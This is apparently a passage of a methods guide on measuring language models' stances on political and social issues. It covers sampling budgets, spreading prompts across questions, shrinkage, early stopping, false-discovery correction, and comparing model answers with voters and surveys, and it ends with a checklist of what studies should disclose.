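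Two thirds of IssueBench's calls go to the positive and negative framings, which test whether a model writes what the user asked for. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini usually did. With the positive framing, at least half of its texts were favorable on 167 of the 212 issues, and with the negative framing, at least half were unfavorable on 197. A researcher who only wants to measure the model's default stance can skip both framings.

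VAL-Bench gives a precise average across its 11,475 issues but almost no information about any single issue, such as sweatshops, because each result is one rating of one pair of answers. Chance error in the overall score is less than one point on the 100-point scale, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 is much larger than chance would explain. Categories are also large enough to compare. Politics has about 2,900 issues and a margin of error of at most 2 points, and civil rights has about 410 issues and a margin of at most 5.

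Gupta and colleagues also report that models answer more consistently on better-known issues. They sorted the issues into five levels of awareness. The lowest level contains only about seven test issues and the highest about 96, so the trend depends mainly on the levels in between.

Ajayi and colleagues needed many questions per topic because they were testing whether a model's preferences were consistent with each other. They had a language model write seven versions of each outcome, ranging from least to most attractive, and the tested models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often as it improves. Averaged over 16 model configurations, this order held across all seven versions in 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning picked the better of two versions 98.8% of the time when shown them side by side, but it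 kept the order against outside alternatives in only 76% of cases. One question per topic could not have detected this inconsistency. However, a single chance dip in how often a model chose a version was enough to break the order, so some failures may be noise.

The 20 trials per pair were probably more than necessary. The trials ran at temperature zero, ten in each option order, so for models that didn't reason first, most repeats probably duplicated earlier answers. One trial in each order would have left enough calls for 300 alternatives instead of 30.

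### New questions before new repeats

Messing used MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, to measure how much precision researchers lose by repeating calls. A plan that made every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a small pilot. The pilot-based plan added questions until all 200 were in use, then added new wordings of the instruction. At large budgets, its error was about half that of a plan that used only one wording.

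*Position* (2025) also advises against repeats, but recommends at least three phrasings of every question and as many questions as the budget then allows. With three phrasings, researchers can estimate how much wording matters for each question. A researcher who mainly wants topic scores and can write enough questions should use extra phrasings on only part of the set.

A few repeats can still be worthwhile when the questions are fixed. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. If the sampled repeats nearly always agree, the interval can be narrower at the same confidence level.

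### Spreading instructions over questions

A researcher who wants to average over ten versions of the instruction might ask every question with all ten, which is called full crossing. With 40 calls for a topic, this leaves room for only four questions. The alternative is to ask 40 questions, four with each version.

Suppose that changing the instruction typically shifts a topic score by 0.10, and that every call uses a new wording of its question. With the illustrative variances, these are the margins for 40 calls:

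| Design | Margin |
|---|---|
| 40 questions, all under one instruction | ±0.24 |
| 4 questions, each under ten instructions | ±0.32 |
| 40 questions, spread over ten instructions | ±0.15 |

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, give a simple procedure for spreading model calls across templates and questions. Each step picks one of the least-used templates and pairs it with one of the least-used questions it hasn't yet been paired with. Choosing pairs entirely at random would leave some templates with very few questions. The researcher still has to decide which instructions count as equivalent, a decision Kishore describes as substantive rather than technical.

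Balanced spreading is enough for an average. Some researchers also want to know how much the result depends on the template, for example how low a model's support for euthanasia would fall under the least favorable 5% of instructions. With only four questions per template, the separate averages are too noisy to show this. Maia Polo and colleagues built a method called PromptEval for this problem. In its simplest version, every template and every question gets one number:

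probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(template number − question number))

The program fits these numbers to the answers it has, predicts the missing combinations, and averages the real and predicted answers for each template. It can estimate a template's result on a question the model never answered under that template because it has data on that question under other templates and on that template with other questions. On MMLU, this accurately estimated the spread across 100 templates with about as many model calls as running two templates in full. The middle of the distribution could be estimated with few calls, but the extremes, such as the lowest 5%, were harder.

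The tests used questions with right answers, so applying the method to opinions takes some care. The simplest version assumes that a template shifts answers to all questions in the same direction. But an instruction that makes a language model say "yes" more often raises measured support on questions where "yes" means support and lowers it where "yes" means opposition. Researchers should therefore fit the statistical model to "yes" answers and convert them to stances afterwards.

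The MMLU results also show why an overall average is a poor guide to single topics. A model's accuracy averaged over all 57 subjects depended little on the template, but within one subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates typically differed by around 10 percentage points for most models. Part of that gap is chance, as it would be with any 100 results.

### Shrinkage

When a topic score comes from few questions, the scores of the other topics contain useful information about it. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on euthanasia, while its average over all topics is 0.60. True scores near 0.60 are more common than true scores near 1, so a score of 0.90 is more likely to be too high than too low. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling the score toward the average, with a weight equal to the reliability of the topic scores:

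weight = variance between topics / (variance between topics + error variance)

shrunk score = overall average + weight × (topic score − overall average)

If the variance between topics is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.025, which is about what eight different questions give, the weight is 0.04 / 0.065 = 0.62. The shrunk score is 0.60 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.78. With 40 questions, the error variance would be about 0.005, the weight 0.89 and the shrunk score 0.87. Shrinkage therefore changes a score less when the score is more precise. With eight questions, it also narrows the margin from 0.31 to 0.24, as much as adding five questions would.

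The researcher can estimate the variance between topics from the same data. Observed scores vary more than true ones because they include error, so the estimate is the variance of the observed scores minus the average error variance. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses this method and sets the estimate to zero if it is negative, in which case every score shrinks to the average. When each question counts as either support or not, *DIAG* (2026) offers a shortcut from work on mathematics questions, which amounts to adding a few imaginary answers at the overall rate. For a topic with 9 supportive answers out of 10 and an overall rate of 0.60, adding five imaginary answers, three of them supportive, gives (9 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.80.

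The measured gains from shrinkage are modest. Raj used a model to predict the scores that 1,394 people gave to chatbot answers. Adjusting the predictions separately for each person reduced the error by 7.0% compared with one adjustment for everybody, and shrinking these adjustments toward the average increased the reduction to 8.6%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate a drug's effect in many small groups of patients and readers take the extreme results too seriously. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that shrunken estimates can predict better than ordinary ones.

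Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for topics that really are unusual. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, describe a trade-off between variance and bias, in which pooling information across groups helps only when it removes more variance than it adds bias. In the example with eight questions, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error for topics whose true score is between about 0.28 and 0.92, and increases it for topics outside that range.

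IssueBench contains topics of this kind, such as racism and domestic violence, which models almost always condemn. If a model scored 0.05 on racism, the same weight of 0.62 would raise the score to 0.26, making firm condemnation look like mild disapproval. The researcher can avoid this by putting crimes and hateful ideologies in their own group and shrinking each score toward its group's average. Using each topic's own error variance also helps, since a topic on which all the answers agree has little error. But eight identical answers give an estimated error of zero, which is too low, so the estimate needs a minimum value.

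Shrunk scores are also less spread out than the true scores, so counting how many exceed 0.80 would underestimate the number of topics on which the model holds a strong view. Fairall and Glinnan recommend showing how the estimates change with the strength of pooling, so that readers can see which results depend on it.

### Stopping early on settled topics

Asking the same number of questions on every topic wastes calls, because some topics need fewer questions than others to reach the same precision. For a margin of 0.10, a topic with an average of 0.95 needs at most 19 questions, while one with a variance of 0.2025 needs 78. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies the same problem for a judge model, where a fixed number of calls must be divided among answers and the model scores some answers much more erratically than others.

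Researchers rarely know the variances in advance but can estimate them as answers come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this automatically. After new answers arrive, it recalculates a credible interval (the range where the true score probably lies) and stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, nearly all with 200 items and ten repeats of each, and a target width of 0.05. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the calls, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Very high and very low scores reached the target width soonest.

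Someone who already asks each question once should expect to save much less, because the full runs repeated every item ten times and most of those repeats would have added little. Pilditch also says leaner designs leave less room for stopping early. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so the tool is more reliable for deciding when to stop than for estimating the final uncertainty.

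Stopping early is risky when rare answers matter. If a model endorses political violence in 1 of 200 answers, the first 50 will probably contain no example, and the topic will seem to need no more sampling. For scores below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop.

Question order also matters. If all the questions on whether euthanasia should be legal come first, the score may settle before the model reaches any about abuse. Shuffling the questions prevents this. A minimum of perhaps ten questions per topic keeps a chance run of identical answers from settling the score too early.

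Stopping as soon as the interval excludes 0.5, when the model appears to favor one side, gives a neutral topic another chance to look one-sided at every check. With an ordinary 95% interval and a check after every answer, far more than 5% of neutral topics would eventually count as support or opposition. A rule based only on the width of the interval largely avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on which side is ahead.

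### A broad pass and a deep one

A researcher who doesn't know in advance which topics deserve attention can split the work into two passes. Suppose the researcher first asks 10 questions on each of 300 topics, which takes 3,000 calls and gives a margin of 0.28 per topic. The researcher then picks the 60 most interesting topics and asks 40 new questions about each, using another 2,400 calls. The new questions alone give each of these topics a margin of 0.14. Giving all 300 topics the same precision would have taken 12,000 calls instead of 5,400.

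The second pass needs new questions because the topics selected for high first-pass scores are disproportionately those whose ten questions happened to draw out support. Paraphrasing the same ten questions would tend to repeat the error, since a question that makes euthanasia look attractive does so in most wordings. Reporting only the second-pass score removes this bias and leaves out just 10 of the 50 questions on each topic.

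The first pass can still miss topics, since one with a true score of 0.70 could easily score 0.55 on ten questions and never reach the second pass. A list made this way is therefore good evidence only about the topics on it. Adding a few randomly chosen topics to the second pass shows how often the first pass misses topics.

### False alarms

If a researcher tests 300 topics at the usual 5% significance level and the model is neutral on all of them, about 15 will still appear to show a lean. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) states the general rule that the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the significance level.

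The *Bonferroni correction*, the strictest common remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A topic's p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model were neutral) must then be below 0.05 / 300 = 0.00017. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real leans. With 40 questions per topic, a score must be above about 0.77 or below 0.23 to count as a lean.

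*False discovery control* has a more modest aim, which is to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged topics below 5%. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) contrasts the two aims and describes the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1 / 300, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2 / 300, and so on.
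3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit, and flag that topic and all those before it.

The 60th limit is 0.05 × 60 / 300 = 0.01. If the 60th smallest p-value is 0.009 and no larger one meets its own limit, the researcher flags 60 topics and can expect at most about three of them to be false alarms. With 40 questions per topic, the cutoff for flagging support is a score of about 0.68, compared with 0.64 without correction and 0.77 with the Bonferroni correction.

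Ajayi and colleagues used this method to test, for each of their 100 outcomes, whether knowing how attractive a version was helped predict a model's choices. About 95% of the outcomes passed. For a base model, 99% passed, even though the model kept the full order in only 10% of cases. Passing shows that an effect exists, but the effect may still be weak or irregular.

Neither correction works when each topic has too few questions. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) gives an example in which each test uses only six comparisons. The smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.14, so the Benjamini-Hochberg method can never flag anything. Question sets have the same problem. If a model supports euthanasia in four out of four questions, the p-value is 2 / 2⁴ = 0.125, because a neutral model that picks sides at random would give four answers on the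 same side that often. Eight out of eight gives 0.008, which is low enough for Benjamini-Hochberg if about 60 of the 300 topics have p-values that small. The Bonferroni correction would require 14 out of 14.

The corrections also account only for chance. If a model tends to say yes and most of the questions treat "yes" as support, many topics will show a lean with p-values small enough to pass correction.

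Rankings have a related problem, because topics reach the top and bottom partly by having the largest errors. Messing gives a formula for the exaggeration when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. The formula also applies when a researcher publishes only the most extreme topics. The expected exaggeration is the standard error times the average maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per topic. For 300 topics, that maximum is about 2.9, so with a standard error of 0.07, a model that was exactly neutral on every topic would still have a highest score of around 0.70 and a lowest of around 0.30.

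Real topics differ, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but a headline such as "the ten topics on which the model is most biased" always contains some. Shrinkage reduces the exaggeration on average, but it doesn't change the order when all topics have the same error variance, so it can't show whether the right topics are in the top ten. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) finds that shrinkage helps most with groups picked out as exceptional when the true differences between groups are small compared with the noise. To check the order, the researcher can resample each topic's questions a thousand times, recompute the ranking each time, and report how often each topic stays in the top ten.

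### Choosing a design

How to divide the calls depends on the purpose of the measurement. The call counts below are for answers that vary about as much as those in the euthanasia example, but a pilot may show that fewer calls are enough.

| Purpose | Topics | Questions and wordings | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find broad patterns, such as economic against social issues | Hundreds or thousands | 1 to 12 questions per topic, one wording each | Report groups of topics, not single ones |
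| Find the topics on which a model takes sides | About 300 | 10 questions, then 40 fresh ones on selected topics | False discovery control, then second-pass scores only |
| Describe a model's stance on a few named topics | 10 to 60 | 40 or more distinct questions, spread over several instructions | A margin for every topic |
| Measure sensitivity to wording | About 30 | 4 questions, 5 paraphrases of each, 2 repeats | Compare paraphrases with repeats |
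| Find the least favorable instructions | A few | Many templates, with calls spread evenly | PromptEval |
| Describe what users receive when they ask for texts | As many as the product requires | Several names per issue, hundreds of writing tasks, one answer each | Average over names and tasks |

The most useful step in comparing two models is to give both the same questions. If each model answers a different set of 40 questions on a topic, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of 0.20. If both answer the same 40, and the difference between their answers has a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions, the margin falls to 0.09.

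A budget of 12,000 calls covers both the two-pass design and a wording test for two models. The two-pass design takes 5,400 calls per model, with the 60 topics chosen from both models' first-pass results. The remaining 1,200 calls are enough to test wording on 15 topics for each model, with four questions per topic, five paraphrases of each question and two repeats.

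## Reading the results and comparing models with people

Topic scores show which side a model takes on each topic. To call the overall pattern left-wing, American or unrepresentative, a researcher also needs a group to compare the model with. The conclusion can depend on whether that group is a political party, a survey population or the model's own users.

### Stances by topic

The April 2026 version of IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, covers ten models, eight from November 2024 and two, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3, from July 2025. Even when the prompts named an issue neutrally, every model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the 212 issues, ranging from 156 issues for the smaller Llama model to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. To check the stance classifier again, the lead researcher labelled 900 of the final texts by hand. The classifier's macro F1 on these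 texts was 0.78, about the same as on the original 500.

The issues are more informative than the count. GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about subjects like domestic violence, the Holocaust and racism. It was most consistently neutral about others like the ethics of abortion and "US Democrats and Republicans", and most positive about gender-inclusive language, cutting carbon emissions and helping the homeless. Few people oppose helping the homeless, but Americans disagree about gender-inclusive language, so the model's usual text on that issue takes a side that many users reject.

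The names of the issues probably explain some of these differences, because "the ethics of abortion" suggests a discussion of both sides, while "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal. The results therefore don't show that the model is more opinionated about climate policy than about abortion.

The ten models' stances were very similar. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each pair of models took each stance, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. It was below 0.03 for all pairs and below 0.01 for models from the same family. These low values overstate the similarity, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. If one model supports an issue in 50% of its texts and another in 70%, their divergence is only 0.03. So the models mostly take the same side, but some take it noticeably more often than others. They differed most on China's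 political system and its internet restrictions, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more favorable or more neutral than the rest.

### Twenty issues and two parties

To find out whether these stances favor a party, Röttger and colleagues compared them with voters' opinions on the same issues. They used iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no questions about politics, and found 20 questions that directly matched IssueBench issues. They recorded the answers of American visitors who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For each issue, they scored both voters and models from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favor.

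The comparison covers six models, the largest from each family. Their average distance was 0.25 to 0.29 from Democrats and 0.72 to 0.81 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, compared with 0.96 for Democrats and −0.24 for Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party.

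The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. If they were equally likely to be closer to either party on each issue, a split this uneven would happen about once in 400 times. But these 20 issues were included because they matched questions on a website, whose operators have good reason to ask about issues that divide the parties. The other 192 issues, which include historical events and crimes, have no voter data. The website's visitors also chose to take part, so they may not represent their parties. The result is good evidence that these models are closer to Democrats on well-known partisan disputes, but it doesn't show how partisan the models are across all 212 issues.

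The scoring can also make a neutral model appear to favor one party. Voters could answer only yes or no, but models could write balanced texts, which count as 0. On same-sex marriage, a model that wrote only balanced texts would be 0.24 from Republicans and 0.96 from Democrats, so it would appear to agree with Republicans. In general, a neutral model looks closer to whichever party is more divided. This effect can't explain the result on same-sex marriage, where the models clearly took a side, but it could matter on issues where they seldom do.

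### Survey populations

Polls provide better samples of people than a website does. Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA, the question set built from 15 Pew surveys, to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. For each question, they compared the share of people who chose each answer with the probability the model assigned to it.

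They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

Suppose everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that is certain of "a fair amount", one step away, scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that is certain of "not at all", three steps away, scores 0. For their cross-national set, GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues instead measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so it would give both models the same score.

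Both studies date from 2023, and their findings are now mainly of historical interest. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models resembled the public about as much as Democrats resemble Republicans on climate change. Base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but it still matched some groups better than others.

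Durmus and colleagues found that their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked the model to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved closer to that country's, sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of speakers of that language.

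### Matching the average or the spread

A model can match a population's average answer, its most common answer or its whole spread of answers, and these are different achievements. Suppose that 40% of people choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Their average is 2.0, the second answer. Four models would score as follows on the OpinionQA measure:

| Model's answers | What it matches | Similarity |
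|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | The whole spread | 1.00 |
| 25% each | Nothing in particular | 0.83 |
| Always the second | The average | 0.73 |
| Always the first | The most common answer | 0.67 |

The model that answers at random scores higher than the two that have a definite and fairly typical opinion. Something similar may have happened in OpinionQA. The base model ada, the smallest of the nine, had a similarity of 0.82 with moderates, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 had 0.71. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 0.99. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, but not the range of views within either group. Reports that use this kind of measure should therefore include the score of a model that answers at random.

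Whether a model should match the spread of human answers depends on its use. If 40% of people oppose euthanasia, matching them means that the same model would oppose it in 40% of its answers. A researcher simulating a survey needs this match, but a user asking for advice gains little from an assistant whose position on euthanasia changes from one answer to the next.

Even a model that matches people's answers question by question may combine them in ways that people don't. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický tested for such patterns with 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Four small models each answered the whole questionnaire many times, each time in a single conversation, which Libovický treated as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation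 between answers to every pair of questions, for models and for people, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations.

The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model that came closest to Americans' average answers was at a distance of 1.62 when it reasoned first and its answers were sampled. Its answers also correlated more strongly with one another than people's do. One possible reason is that a model's earlier answers remain in the conversation and may make its later answers more consistent with them.

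This is a serious objection to using such models as stand-ins for a population. It matters less for someone who only wants to know one model's opinions, because nobody expects a single respondent to reproduce the correlations of a whole country. Libovický's other objection, which applies to both uses, is that results depend on how similarity is measured. Two common measures, the mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, had a correlation of only 0.47 across his tests. A model that looks close to Americans on one may not on the other, so he recommends reporting several measures.

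### Two tests from the summer of 2026

Two recent tests reached very different results on how far models lean politically. In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, five of the six gave only left-leaning arguments at least 40% of the time. The five included Arya, which the social media platform Gab promotes as conservative.

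The other test, the Swedish election study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings to collect about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the result as showing no clear party preference, except in Grok.

Five companies had a model in both tests:

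| Company | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: proposals with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 | Sweden: closest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | Social Democrats and Center Party, almost tied |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | Social Democrats |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | Social Democrats |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | Social Democrats and Moderates, almost tied |
| Google | 7% | 43 | Social Democrats |

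OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the first test and the most neutral in the second. The tests used different versions of it, which may explain part of the difference. But both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so version changes can't explain all the differences between the two sets of results.

The tasks were different too. The Post asked political questions, while the Swedish researchers asked for essays, policy briefs, social media posts and other texts. A model may give one side's case when asked a direct question and still write a balanced policy brief.

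Scoring probably made an even bigger difference. The Post counted answers whose arguments all came from one side of American politics. The Swedish researchers scored each text from −2 (only against the proposal) to 2 (only for it) and averaged the scores for each proposal. They then measured how far this average was from each party's position, and averaged the distances over the 97 proposals on which all eight parties had a position. The political centre also differs between the two studies. The Swedish researchers point out that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare, so a text that is moderate in Sweden can be left-wing in the United States.

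The study provides only weak evidence that the models occupy the middle of Swedish politics. The parties' positions are coded −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall in this range. Comparisons of every pair of parties for each model also found no significant differences in distance after a correction for multiple tests. The data are consistent with no model clearly favoring a party, but they don't show that the models are close to the centre parties.

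Some of the texts may also support a proposal because the prompt mentions it. On average, the five models other than Grok favored both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), which are politically opposite proposals. One of the study's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which seems to request only one side. If the models tend to support whatever is proposed, a party that agrees with many of the proposals will look closer to them. The study is a preliminary draft, and its human check of the stance classifier is unfinished.

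The Post's test has different weaknesses. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If so, Anthropic's 43% has a margin of error of about 18 points and differs from xAI's 40% by one answer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer isn't always better. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Google's Gemini offered an argument in favor, which raised its score for balance.

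Left-right sorting is also difficult to automate. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A researcher who uses a model as the judge could therefore find a left lean in balanced texts.

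Researchers can also ask users how slanted a model seems. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, which matches the two ends of the Post's ranking a year later. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, warn that people may also perceive factual information as slanted, so their method shows whether users will find a model fair rather than whether it is accurate.

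Researchers in other countries have used other reference points. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that used a Danish voting advice application and placed popular models in the centre or left of it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models* compares models with parties' votes in parliament on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. Using votes avoids the need to interpret party manifestos, though a party may vote against its own views to keep a coalition together.

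Language models have leaned left in American tests using writing tasks, direct questions and users' ratings, so the direction of the lean is fairly well established for the United States. Its size and how models rank on it are much less certain.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a topic with ten questions and 0.3 on a topic with two. Averaging all twelve questions gives (10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.80, while averaging the two topic scores gives 0.60. The first average depends on how many questions each topic has. In OpinionQA, which has 73 questions on guns and 3 on the military, an average over questions would count guns about 24 times as much as the military.

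Equal weights for topics are usually better, but they make the result less precise, because the topic with two questions now determines half of it. If single answers vary as much as in the earlier euthanasia example, the margin of error rises from 0.25 to 0.34. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment about how much each topic matters. If voters care three times as much about the second topic, a researcher might give it three quarters of the weight. The average then falls to 0.45, which puts the model on the other side of neutral even though its answers haven't changed. The Swedish researchers gave every proposal equal weight and acknowledge that they ignored how much each mattered in the campaign.

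Averaging over topics also requires scoring them all in a common direction. On a left-right scale, support for gun rights and support for abortion rights have to count in opposite directions, and some topics, such as euthanasia, don't fit the scale easily. Even then, opposite leans cancel, so a model that is firmly left-wing on welfare and firmly right-wing on crime can have the same average as one that never takes a side.

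Grok's average position in the Swedish study hides its stances on particular subjects, which are what users get when they ask about those subjects. Its average distances from the Social Democrats and from the Moderates, the main party of the right, differed by only about 0.002, which suggests that it is centrist. But it scored 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where the other models averaged −0.03. It also opposed a third legal gender (−0.46). In the Post's test, Grok similarly leaned left more often than right overall but gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights.

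Older models had such exceptions too. Santurkar and colleagues checked which group each model most resembled on each topic, and found that text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion.

### One component behind many scores

Scores on different topics may also share a common cause. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotions, well-being and values. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, weighted the questionnaires equally, and used *principal component analysis* to find the combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

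The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. With 50 models and 45 unrelated questionnaires, chance alone would produce a first component that explained about 8%. A single number per model therefore accounts for nearly half of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires, although the questionnaires are supposed to measure many different traits.

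Plisiecki and colleagues think that this number partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. To test this, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming them. A score built from the questions on which models disagreed less under this instruction correlated at 0.86 with the component. Socially desirable answering also contributed, but six human-rated properties of the questions explained only 22.1% of the variance in how closely each question followed the component.

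A habit of agreeing with statements could also contribute, since none of the six properties was whether agreement counts positively or negatively. This habit can't be the whole explanation, because agreeing with some statements, such as those about loneliness, went with a lower score on the component.

These questionnaires are mostly about feelings and behaviour, so the 47.1% figure doesn't apply to political topics. But anyone with topic scores for a few dozen models can run the same analysis. If one component dominates and also correlates with the models' refusal rates or their share of "yes" answers, a ranking of the models on euthanasia may mainly reflect how they handle questions in general.

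### Item response models

A plain average treats every question as equally informative. *Item response models*, which testing organisations use to score exams, estimate from the data how much each question reveals. In the simplest version with weights, each model has a position and each question has a position and a weight:

probability of a given answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−weight × (model's position − question's position)))

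Suppose two questions have a position of 0, one with a weight of 2 and the other with a weight of 0.5. A model at position 1 gives the answer with probability 0.88 on the first question and 0.62 on the second. For a model at −1, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The first question separates the two models much better, so it counts for more when the program estimates their positions. A question that every model answers the same way has almost no influence. The method can also place models on one scale when they answered different sets of questions, as long as the sets overlap enough.

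Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* to separate refusals from political lean. They wrote 105 test prompts based on American ideas of liberal and conservative positions, and a language model sorted the free-text answers into four degrees of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". They fitted one item response model to whether a language model declined to answer, and a second to the direction of its answers. To anchor the scale, they fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They concluded that the original versions often avoided taking a position rather than favoring one side.

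Separating refusals in this way is useful, but the rest of the result is less reliable. For each prompt, Wachter and colleagues collected 105 answers from each of six models and treated the 630 answers as a large enough sample for the method. But repeated answers from one model aren't separate respondents, so the estimates of how well each question separates models depend on only six models, four of which the researchers had trained to differ. The printed formulas also have a minus sign in the denominator where the standard statistical model has a plus, which matters to anyone programming the method.

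A question can get a large statistical weight without being important. If models differ mainly in how often they say "yes", the program will give the most weight to the questions that reveal this difference. The method works best with dozens of models, a balanced set of questions and a separate fit for each policy area. With fewer models, averages by topic are easier to check and lose little information.

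### What to disclose

Missing details can make a result impossible to interpret. Libovický lists 25 earlier studies that compare models with surveys, and for eight of them his table marks how the models produced their answers as uncertain or unspecified. Changing how the Mistral model produced its answers moved them from close to Americans' answers to further away than any country's.

Technical failures should be reported just as openly. In the Swedish study, 1,952 of the 148,302 responses were blank, and 1,720 of those came from DeepSeek, about 7% of its total. The collection program had recorded the blank responses as complete, so the researchers found the problem only in a later audit. Because they published the count for each model, readers know to be more careful with DeepSeek's results.

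A report on a model's opinions should include at least the following:

| What to disclose | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, the service used and the dates of collection | Judge whether the results apply to the model they use |
| Every question, paraphrase and instruction, with the answer that counts as support | Find mislabelled questions and an excess of questions where "yes" means support |
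| Answer format, option order, temperature, reasoning setting and answers per prompt | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
| Refusals, invalid answers and blanks, by model and topic | Recompute the scores under another rule |
| The stance classifier, its instructions and a table of its errors on hand-labelled answers | Correct the totals |
| A score, a number of distinct questions and a margin of error for every topic | See which topics the data can say something about |
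| The weights behind any overall score, and the result under at least one other set of weights | Tell whether the conclusion depends on the weights |
| Who the people or parties in the comparison are, when they answered and how their questions match the model's | Decide what the comparison covers |
| The scores of a model that is always neutral and of one that answers at random | Tell agreement with people from a lack of any stance |
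| The answers themselves | Check everything else |
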